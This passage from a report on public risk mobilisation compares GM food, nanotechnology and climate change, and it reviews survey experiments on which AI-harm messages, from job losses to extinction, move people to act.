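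Americans also had less opportunity to refuse GM food. The argument in Europe began when 2% of American soya was GM. By late 1999 about 60% of the food in American grocery stores contained GM ingredients, none of it labelled, and only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold any. They were less content with GM food than their shopping suggests. The Non-GMO Report's *Surveys show similar views among Americans and Europeans toward genetically modified foods* cites a poll in which 90% of Americans wanted GM labels and 48% said they would not buy fresh vegetables labelled as GM. The publication serves producers who sell non-GM food, so it had reason to stress the similarity. But Rowe and Watermeyer, reviewing many surveys for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, also conclude that American and European attitudes differ mainly in degree.

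### Moral objection or fear of harm

Safety data should be less likely to change the minds of people who oppose genetically modified food on principle. To measure such opposition, Scott and colleagues surveyed a sample that matched the American population in age, gender and income in 2013. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. The researchers classed 71% of these opponents as absolute opponents because they also agreed that it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

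Everyone also read four scenarios in which someone ate a GM food, such as a tomato with added genes to keep it fresh, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Supporters averaged 2.6, absolute opponents 5.5 and other opponents 4.4. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers allowed for how risky people thought the food was. In a pilot study, reading ten arguments for GM food, including its potential to prevent blindness among the poor, did not reliably reduce absolute opposition.

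Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the survey data and disagreed. Among the absolute opponents, perceived risk strongly predicted support for restrictions, while disgust did not once they controlled for risk and anger. They also objected to the wording of the question. Most people would say that child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits, but they would say so because it harms children and they cannot imagine a version that does not. Someone who believes that GM food causes cancer may answer for the same kind of reason. The original researchers rejected this criticism, arguing that disgust may be part of what makes the food seem risky, in which case controlling for risk hides some of disgust's effect.

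Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, suspected that people say "disgusting" when they mean something else. They asked 130 students how unpleasant events affected them, with separate ratings for nausea and for feeling "creeped out", and weeks later asked for their views on new technologies. Students who were easily creeped out were more likely to want GM food and other technologies banned whatever the benefits, while those who were easily nauseated were not. Students at one university are a small basis for a claim about the public, and the two camps have kept arguing since. The critics have shown that a person's claim to be immune to evidence is poor proof that they are.

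Absolute opponents may still matter for protest. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) surveyed 1,599 people and found that 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France were absolutely opposed. These people were more willing than other opponents to take part in activism, but that willingness guarantees little. About 53% of all Americans were absolutely opposed in results the same researchers presented in 2019 (*In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*), yet most of them presumably ate GM maize or soya every week.

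### Why refusing was easy in Europe

People eat GM food, so any harm would be to their own bodies, and in 1996 they had no way to opt out. Iceland's chief executive complained that "the public are being used as guinea pigs without their knowledge." The first GM crops also cut costs for farmers but not noticeably for shoppers, whose bread and margarine tasted the same as before. The tomato paste had offered both a lower price and a choice, which probably explains much of why shoppers accepted it more easily.

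Opponents also had a company to blame. British newspapers called Monsanto the "Frankenstein food giant" and the "biotech bully boy". Novartis and Zeneca sold GM crops too, but Monsanto was American and its soya had arrived first, without labels. Rumours about a "terminator" gene, which would make seeds sterile so that farmers had to buy new ones every year, made the company look worse.

Above all, shoppers could refuse genetically modified food with very little sacrifice. They did not have to give up bread, because a supermarket could tell its suppliers to find other soya, and once one chain had done so, its rivals risked looking careless. The supermarkets made most of the changes, and many customers took part in the boycott by shopping where they always had. This was an even smaller sacrifice than giving up spray cans.

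### Nanotechnology, the next controversy that never came

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, for products such as transparent sunscreens and stain-resistant cloth. *From Bio to Nano*, by Kearnes and colleagues, describes widespread speculation in the early 2000s that it would have a similarly rough reception to GM food. *Not Another GMO* (Jaspers, 2012) traces the exaggerated promises and fears that surrounded both technologies. Like GM food, nanotechnology was new, invisible and in the hands of large companies. Prince Charles, who had said that GM food took mankind into "realms that belong to God", also worried publicly about nanotechnology.

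Nanotechnology even had its own imagined catastrophe, "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines escape human control and consume every living thing on Earth. It also had something like a signal event in 2006, when about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The maker recalled the spray, and tests later found no nanoparticles in it. Some French activists disrupted public meetings about nanotechnology a few years later, but no boycott followed and no government stopped approving products.

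One explanation is that officials had learned from GM food. The political scientist Christopher Bosso points out that governments paid for research into nanotechnology's health and environmental risks while the industry was still developing. If this research kept the public calm, the forecast failed because people acted on it, and its failure tells us little about whether the reasoning was sound. But that explanation is hard to check, and most people had probably never heard of the research. It may matter more that nanotechnology had no equivalent of Monsanto or BSE, and that few people knew which products contained it.

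Such explanations are easy to find afterwards. Forecasters in the early 2000s, with the GM controversy fresh in their minds, expected nanotechnology to follow the same course because it shared the features that seemed important: novelty, invisibility, corporate power and a frightening image. Those features were not enough. Frewer and colleagues wrote in 2002 that researchers struggle to predict when the conditions for amplification will occur. The forecasters' failure should lower confidence in any forecast, including those about AI, that relies mainly on a hazard's resemblance to an earlier one. Grey goo is also the closest precedent here for loss of control over AI, since both involve machines that escape their makers. It was vivid and easy to explain, but no such machines existed, and few people worried enough to act.

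### The eight features and the four outcomes

| Feature | GM food in Europe | GM food in the United States | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | Moderate, and higher in some countries | Low in the 1990s | Low, despite grey goo |
| Novelty | High | High, though few noticed the change | High |
| Shared image | Strong: "Frankenstein food" | Weak, apart from the monarch butterflies that GM maize killed in a laboratory test | Grey goo, which few people knew |
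| Nearness | On the dinner plate | On the dinner plate, without most people knowing | In everyday products, without most people knowing |
| Identifiable culprit | Monsanto | Monsanto and Aventis, with less public anger | None |
| Signal event | BSE, which had nothing to do with GM, and then Pusztai's claims | StarLink, which officials seemed to handle well | Magic Nano, briefly |
| Affordable demand | Yes: keep it out of the shops | Expensive by 1999, because most processed food contained it | None that many people wanted |
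| Organisations | Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer groups and Green parties in government | Similar groups with less influence | A few small ones |

Concern about GM food was widespread in Europe by the mid-1990s, before the issue was prominent, and continued after news coverage faded. Public attention came in short bursts, the strongest in February 1999. Most people who acted did so through their shopping choices, but some risked prosecution. In July 1999 Greenpeace volunteers cut down a field of GM maize in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. Governments halted approvals, a severe response to a hazard with no recorded victims. They did so partly because supermarkets had already withdrawn GM products, so the halt took nothing away from voters.

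## Climate change: high concern, low priority and a late movement

European shoppers got GM food out of their supermarkets within about three years of its arrival, although no one could name a person it had harmed. Climate change has a much stronger scientific case behind it and a growing record of damage. The climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun, but large, sustained protests did not follow for another thirty years.

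### Many worried people, few who put it first

In March 2026, 44% of Americans worried a great deal about climate change and another 22% worried a fair amount, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Since the series began in 1989, the share who worried a great deal has ranged from 25% in 2011 to 46% in 2020. The share who expected climate change to threaten them or their way of life during their lifetimes was 45%, up from 25% in 1997.

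Gallup also regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, less than 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change in that same March, and 1% did in every month from April to September. In September, 31% named an economic problem and 30% named the government or poor leadership. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) found similar priorities across 107 countries and areas, with the economy, work, governance and safety at the top.

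The wording of the question makes a large difference. Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues* lets people pick three issues from a list, and 14.5% picked climate change in 2026. The figure was 26.4% in 2024, but the list seems to have changed since. Surveys that ask only about climate get much higher numbers. In George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 25% of registered voters said they would vote only for a candidate who supported using less fossil fuel. If a quarter of voters did this, climate would be one of the decisive issues in American elections, which is hard to believe when 1% of Americans name it first.

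Before 2018, large climate marches were rare and isolated. Several hundred thousand people marched through Manhattan in September 2014, before a United Nations summit, but politics changed little afterwards.

### Learning from statistics instead of experience

Elke Weber offered an early psychological explanation in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argues that people feel a risk most strongly when it has already hurt them, and much less when experts describe it in numbers.

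She illustrates the difference with a card game played for real money. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other deck, 45 cards paid $10 and 5 paid nothing, so the average was also $9. When players saw the odds in a chart, 72% chose the certain $9, but only 24% did when they learned the odds by drawing as many cards as they liked. People are influenced most by recent draws, which usually don't include a rare loss, so the gamble feels safe. When a loss does come up, they tend to overreact.

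In 2006 most Americans had not knowingly suffered from climate change, so experience gave them little reason for alarm. Scientists' descriptions did not frighten them either, because gradual warming evokes little dread. People know what hot weather is like, and they may feel they could always move from Miami to Vancouver. Weber thought people would eventually worry as the damage worsened, but perhaps too late.

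Many more people now have that experience. In a March 2026 poll by Change Research (*Americans Feel Climate Events, Split on Federal Action*, 2026), two-thirds of American voters reported at least one extreme weather event in the past year. Some evidence suggests that such events raise concern. The share of Australians who were very concerned about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, a period that included the catastrophic bushfires of 2019–20. Gallup found that Americans' worry rose by at least five points in each of three years when most people reported an unusually warm winter.

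The largest international comparison, *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025), combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of how many people in each country had faced each of seven kinds of extreme weather. For five of the seven, greater exposure did not predict more support for climate policies. Support was higher in countries with more wildfires and lower in those with more heavy rain, but both links disappeared when the researchers allowed for land area and existing beliefs about climate change. People who believed climate change had made the weather worse did tend to support the policies more.

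This study measured exposure by country, so it cannot show how a flood affects the people it floods. People who already favour climate policies may also be quicker to blame climate change for a storm. Still, Weber had already written in a footnote that a disaster would change minds only if the public connected it with global warming. Experiencing bad weather does not supply that connection, so people also need the scientists' description.

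### A limited pool of worry, or of attention

Weber also popularised the idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which growing worry about one danger reduces worry about others. In one experiment, Argentine farmers made the same planting decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather, and rated their worries from 0 to 10 each time. Their worry about the climate rose, but their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber used this idea to explain why American concern about climate change dipped after the terrorist attacks of 2001 and during the financial crisis of 2008.

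COVID-19 was a much bigger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British adults in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious during lockdown as before, and the fourth fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

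*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in the United States, Italy and China. Attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about it did not. Weber, the theory's best-known advocate, was one of the researchers behind this revision. The main contrary evidence is *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets*, which analysed nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022 and found that expressions of fear and anxiety declined. But people who post about the climate are an unusual group, and the most frightened may have posted less.

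Limited attention explains the gap between concern and salience rather well. People can stay worried about something they seldom think about, and when asked to name the country's biggest problem, they name whatever is on their minds that week.

Weber describes a related habit that might hold back mobilisation, the "single action bias". People who worry about a danger tend to do one thing about it and then stop, apparently because the first step relieves their worry. Farmers who could store grain, for example, were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, though they may have had less need of insurance. If the bias is real, a person who recycles or buys an electric car may feel too relieved to join a march.

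### Psychological distance

Many campaigners have blamed public inaction on psychological distance, the sense that climate change will happen later, elsewhere and to other people. The idea comes from research on how people imagine events. They think of distant events abstractly and near ones in detail, and emotion comes mostly from the details. The usual advice is therefore to show local heatwaves instead of polar bears.

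van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for this advice. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), an article by the psychologist Ben Newell, summarises the review. It covered 27 polls from around the world, in which most people saw climate change as happening now and nearby. Almost half of Americans already thought so in 1997. People who saw it as more distant did not reliably do less about it, and in some studies those who thought it affected faraway places were more willing to act. The review also examined 30 studies that tried to make climate change feel closer, for instance by showing videos of local damage. It found very little evidence that these attempts led people to do more.

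Distance may still matter despite the review, because believing that something is happening nearby differs from expecting it to hurt oneself. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 61% of Americans thought the effects of global warming had begun, but only 45% expected a threat to their own way of life. The experiments suggest that either campaigners cannot close that gap with a video or closing it does little to make people act. Newell would rather put the effort into making action easier and persuading people that it works. Similarly, activists in the nuclear freeze campaign differed from other people mainly in believing that citizens could reduce the danger.

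### Party and identity

Another common explanation is that people know too little science to understand the danger. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012). They asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested participants' knowledge of science, with questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and their skill with numbers. Those who scored higher on these tests were very slightly less worried.

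Values made a much larger difference. The researchers asked people whether they favoured clear social ranks or equality, and whether they thought individuals or society should be responsible for people's welfare. Those who favoured rank and individual responsibility rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and shared responsibility rated it at 7.4. The gap was widest among people who knew the most science, which suggests that ignorance did not cause the disagreement.

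Kahan and colleagues explain this as a conflict of interest. A refinery worker in Oklahoma City who voices concern about climate change could lose friends at work, while his opinion has no measurable effect on the climate. He therefore benefits from believing what his friends believe, and a scientific education makes him better at finding arguments for it. The data fit this account but don't prove it. They come from a single survey, in which scientific knowledge accounted for less than 2% of the variation in concern within either group. Well-informed people on each side may also just have heard more from their own side's politicians and newspapers. Kahan and colleagues called for experiments to check their interpretation.

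The gap between the two groups was also wider than party and ideology alone would predict, even between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. Party still matters a great deal, however, and in Gallup's figures the parties have moved far apart over the past twenty-five years.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed rising temperatures mainly on human pollution, 2001 | 72% | 59% | 52% |
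| The same, 2026 | 90% | 65% | 28% |
| Worried a great deal, average for 2009–2016 | 49% | 29% | 15% |
| The same, average since 2017 | 69% | 45% | 11% |

In 2001 a majority of Republicans accepted that people were warming the planet, so the hazard itself does not force the parties apart. They now also disagree about whether climate change is causing harm. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 68% of Democrats thought it was harming people in the United States a great deal or quite a bit. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that only a fifth of Republicans saw harm, but that nearly half of Republicans under 30 thought the country was doing too little. The split may therefore narrow as younger Republicans replace older ones, unless their views change with age.

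Party identity explains why concern stopped growing and why American climate policy reverses with each change of president. It is a much weaker explanation for why there has been so little action, because Democrats seldom name climate change as the top problem either. If even one in ten Democrats had done so, the national figure would have been well above 1%.

### Misjudging what other people think

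People may also stay out of the climate movement because they think they are in a minority. The main evidence comes from *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Interviewers asked whether people would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what share of their fellow citizens they thought would. Worldwide, 69% said they would give the money, but the average guess was 43%. In the same survey, 89% wanted their government to do more.

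Grist, an environmental news site, describes a similar mistake among Americans, who think only a minority supports policies such as a carbon tax when most people do. The mistake could reinforce itself, because people who think they are alone keep quiet, and their silence makes others feel alone too.

Some of the gap may be an illusion. People who have no idea of the answer tend to guess near 50%, which looks like pessimism when the true figure is high. It is also easy to promise an interviewer money, and the people guessing may have been thinking of what their neighbours would actually pay. If so, their low guesses may be fairly accurate, because support shrinks when a policy has an obvious price. In Cologna and colleagues' survey, 82% very much supported protecting forests, but only 29% very much supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Only 22% very much supported taxes on foods such as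 beef, and 40% did not support those taxes at all.

### What changed in 2018 and 2019

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a fifteen-year-old Swede, skipped school to sit outside her country's parliament. In October the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. Journalists shortened this to "twelve years" in headlines. That autumn a new British group, Extinction Rebellion, began blocking bridges in London.

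Pupils in other countries copied Thunberg, and by spring 2019 organisers counted 1.4 million strikers in 128 countries. In September they invited adults too, and counted more than six million strikers over a week. In April that year, Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. The group wanted Britain to reach net zero emissions by 2025, with an assembly of randomly chosen citizens directing the effort.

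The physics of climate change and most people's experience of the weather were the same as in 2017, but the campaign around climate change had changed in four ways.

- **A deadline.** A date gave a gradual process some urgency, although the climate would not suddenly collapse in 2030. Deadlines had failed before, however. In 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, gave the world 100 months to avoid runaway warming, and nothing like the 2019 protests followed.
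- **A protagonist.** Thunberg was a child speaking about her own future, so reporters could write about a person instead of a temperature graph. Any pupil could also do what she had done.
- **A tactic.** A strike cost a pupil one day of lessons, and schools already brought together hundreds of people of the same age who knew each other. Extinction Rebellion asked more of its members, many of whom meant to be arrested. It took the idea from research on peaceful movements that had toppled governments with the active support of a small part of the population.
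- **A target.** Earlier campaigns had often asked people to drive less or change their light bulbs. The new ones blamed governments, and nobody had to defend their own holidays before joining.

These changes came within about eight months of each other, so no one can say how much each one mattered. The tactic and the target probably mattered more than the deadline, which earlier campaigners had tried. Luck also played some part, because other people had protested alone outside parliaments without anyone copying them.

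Even then, few people took part. Only 3% of Evensen and colleagues' British sample said they or a family member had joined a school strike, and 3% said the same of Extinction Rebellion's protests. The protests grew because a small minority became much more active, while most of the worried majority did no more than before.

### What the protests did to public opinion

Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, measured the effect of the London blockades. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 832 people before the protests, then surveyed as many of them as they could again during and after the protests. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%. Environmental concern rose by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is a small change.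 On average, people became no more willing to take part in activism and no more dissatisfied with the government, but they became more divided over activism itself.

In a separate experiment, 1,441 people saw either an unrelated video or one of three reports about the first day of the blockades. Extinction Rebellion's own video made people much more supportive of disruptive protest, and a BBC report made them slightly more so. An article in the *Daily Mail*, a conservative newspaper, did not change that support but made people slightly less willing to become activists. None of the reports changed environmental concern.

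That last result makes it harder to credit the blockades with the national rise in concern, as does the finding that concern rose no more among people who had learned of Extinction Rebellion than among those who had not. Other things may have contributed, such as a BBC documentary on climate change that David Attenborough presented in the same week. Kenward was a member of Extinction Rebellion, which commissioned the data collection, though the researchers registered their main predictions before analysing the data. They think the protests probably caused some of the rise in concern and added a few activists, but led to no major growth in the movement.

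Later protests achieved even less. In April 2022 Just Stop Oil, another British group, blockaded oil depots to demand an end to new drilling. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* reports three surveys of about 2,000 people each, commissioned by the research group Social Change Lab. 18% supported the protests and 56% opposed them, but support for climate policies did not fall. Concern about climate change did not rise. The share willing to take part in climate activism went from 8.7% to 11.3%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

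Social Change Lab suggests that many Britons were already about as worried as they were likely to become, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had taken over the news. Google searches for Just Stop Oil peaked at 3% of the highest figure for Extinction Rebellion. Social Change Lab's explanation fits the idea that public attention is limited, though road blockades may also have become less newsworthy with repetition.

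### The movement by 2026

The pandemic interrupted the climate strikes in 2020, and later ones drew far fewer people. Extinction Rebellion announced at the start of 2023 that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic. Thunberg ended her school strike that June, when she finished school. Just Stop Oil held its last protest in April 2025, after British courts had jailed several of its members. It could claim some success, because the Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences.

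The Trump administration reversed American climate policy, withdrawing the United States from the IPCC and, according to Change Research, ending carbon dioxide monitoring at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. Gallup suggests that the reversal may have kept concern high, since more Americans now think the news understates climate change. That concern has not produced new protests on the scale of 2019.

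### Which features changed

| Feature | Before 2018 | In 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Low to moderate, because gradual warming seemed familiar | Strong among activists, and only slightly higher in the public |
| Novelty | Low: the warnings were thirty years old | The same |
| Shared image | A polar bear on melting ice, which never worked as the ozone hole did | A girl with a placard |
| Nearness | Many people thought it had begun, but fewer expected it to hurt them | A date within the strikers' youth |
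| Identifiable culprit | Oil companies, and everyone who drove a car | Governments that had failed to act |
| Signal event | Storms and fires, which many people put down to bad weather | The IPCC's report, for those who already cared |
| Affordable demand | None that cut emissions much at little cost | Declaring an emergency was cheap; net zero by 2025 would have been extremely expensive |
| Organisations | Large environmental groups, better at lobbying than at protest | New groups built for protest, with schools as meeting places |

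Public concern about climate change was high before the movement and remained high after it. In the United States, the issue stayed a low priority regardless of the level of concern. Mobilisation rose steeply for about a year and then fell, although the hazard was still growing.

Policy is the hardest outcome to link to the protests. In June 2019, two months after the London blockades, Britain became the first major economy to legislate for net zero emissions by 2050. It later set up a citizens' assembly, as Extinction Rebellion had demanded, but the assembly was only advisory. Ministers had already asked their advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, before most people had heard of the group. Kenward and Brick doubt that the protests improved environmental policy. The protests may have made the government act sooner, but a target thirty years away required very little of voters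 in 2019.

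## Experiments on which AI harms make people willing to act

Far more people worry about climate change than take part in protests about it. Campaigners who want the public to act on AI face a similar gap, and polls that measure concern cannot show how to close it. Several research teams have tested warnings about AI on the public, and four of their studies, published between April 2025 and March 2026, included warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Only one of the four gave participants a chance to act.

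All four teams finished before the September 2026 warnings about loss of control. That month 63% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Earlier polls found about 60% concerned about losing control of AI, so worry may not have grown much, although the questions differed. But attention and anger can change faster than worry, so the same experiments might give different rankings today.

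### Ranking messages: jobs first, extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one they saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

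This method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose. When people rate messages one at a time, they tend to give most of them high marks. The simplest way to score the choices is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose that ten people see the same four messages and choose as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
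|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mental health | 1 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 6 | −0.6 |

The scores always add up to zero because each person makes one positive and one negative choice, so some messages must score below zero even if all of them are good. Ten people who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages and ten people with the same preferences who would never sign anything would both produce this table. The scores therefore rank the messages but don't show whether any of them moves people to act. The American survey also had no comparison group that read nothing, and it didn't give anyone a petition to sign.

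Jobs had the highest average score in the real survey. Children came next, with the most consistent scores across its three messages. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and people picked it as least compelling less often than the other three themes. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, which called AI "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real". The other two averaged about zero. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

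Although the jobs theme succeeded, people in focus groups who cared deeply about their jobs rarely thought of losing one to AI as a political matter. Many believed it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy suggests the same gap between worry and politics. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found widespread pessimism about what AI would do to jobs and substantial demand for government action, but they still describe AI as an issue that has not strongly polarised politics in rich democracies.

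Two of the four people who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI and has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of the technology. Of the other two, one works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the other for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The writers take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on everyday harms and use the pressure this creates to win rules that also cover catastrophic ones.

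### A real petition and an index

Social Change Lab, the British group that had studied the Just Stop Oil protests, published a stronger test in March 2026. In a survey of 3,467 British adults, with plans registered before data collection, it randomly assigned participants to read about different AI harms. It measured how willing they were to act and invited them to sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did.

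The lab combined its measurements into an index of how strongly each harm mobilised people. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

Environmental harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the lab gave the top harm that score and scaled the rest against it. Extinction risk's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on it. Scores on such a scale are a poor guide to the size of an effect. If 20% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, for example, the top harm would score 100 whether reading about it raised that share slightly or greatly.

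| | Sign after reading about the environment | Sign after reading about extinction | Gains, in percentage points | Scaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 27% | 21% | 7 and 1 | 100 and 14 |
| Case B | 55% | 25% | 35 and 5 | 100 and 14 |

A score of 14 is compatible with both Case A, where the choice of harm hardly matters, and Case B, where it would make a large difference to a campaign and even the extinction message would be worth using. The score also does not mean that reading about extinction made anyone less willing to act.

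The size of the groups limits how small a difference the study could detect. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, the lab planned to use eight groups. If it did, each group had about 430 people. With about a quarter of them signing, chance could produce a gap of nearly six percentage points between any two groups. The lab could therefore be fairly sure that a difference like the one in Case B was real, but could hardly be sure of the one in Case A.

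The British and American rankings agree about extinction and may not disagree about jobs. Jobs came first in the American survey, but that survey did not include the environmental theme, which came first in Britain. Other evidence suggests that environmental arguments against AI work. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. The experiment measured opinions, though, and did not require participants to act on them.

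Social Change Lab has interests that could favour different results. Its proposal promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, and many of those campaigners talk mainly about extinction. But its recent donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder once worked with Extinction Rebellion. None of this suggests that anyone skewed the results, and random assignment and advance registration leave less room to do so. Still, the people who chose and wrote the texts could have described an environmental harm more persuasively than a danger they know less well.

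### Anger as a predictor of action

Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act if they thought the harm was happening now and were concerned for others, especially people they felt responsible for. The lab had expected anger to matter. Its June 2025 essay, republished by NationofChange as *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), listed grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement and called anger the most obvious ingredient.

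The lab could randomly assign texts but not how angry people became. People who already distrust technology companies may be quicker both to get angry and to sign. If so, making calmer people angry would achieve less than the finding implies. According to PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign*, outrage helps a petition to spread but does not reliably bring signatures. Some people may share a petition only to show that they are angry.

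Still, the link with anger fits the older cases. People had nobody to blame for radon, while European shoppers could blame Monsanto for genetically modified food. People can already be angry about a data centre that raises their bills, but a warning about extinction describes something that no company has yet done, so it is more likely to cause fear or disbelief than anger.

News can also change what people are angry about within days. Early in 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexual images of real people without their consent. In the week that scandal drew the most attention, anger about child safety rose sharply in the written answers to the lab's survey. A message about extinction might similarly do better after a frightening incident than it did in this survey.

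### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Other critics of extinction warnings say that talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already does, and that the companies benefit. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates and campaigns on automated decision-making. He says that tobacco executives, meeting at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953, decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives avoid arguments about present harms by pointing to enormous future ones.

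Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a series of events in 2023. In March, Musk and other executives called for a halt to new language models, but none of them halted. At the time, politicians were negotiating the European Union's AI Act, which threatened the companies with rules on matters such as discrimination. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and then, moments later, praised the American companies' voluntary rules. He says she went on to push for a weaker AI Act.

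The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested how warnings about AI affect the public. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments, published in 2025, with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits.

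The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants were still much more worried about biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity. This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about other problems.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because it measured worry and the charge of distraction is mainly about attention. People seem able to worry about several dangers at once, but Kayser-Bril is mostly talking about politicians, and a minister with one hour for AI has to choose how to spend it, however many dangers worry her. Climate research found that COVID-19 similarly reduced attention to climate change without reducing worry about it. Reading a few headlines is also a much milder experience than years of news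 coverage.

Kayser-Bril's argument has gaps. Executives who ignored a moratorium they had requested may have been insincere, or they may have feared that rivals would carry on. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks and had its own reasons for writing it. The AI Act became law in 2024 with rules on discriminatory systems as well as on the most powerful models. He shows that politicians began to talk about extinction at a time that suited the companies, but not that this talk weakened the rules.

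### An audience that chose to come

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It argues that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

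*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an audience's answers to the same anonymous questionnaire before and after the event. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose between broad ranges, so it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

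| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

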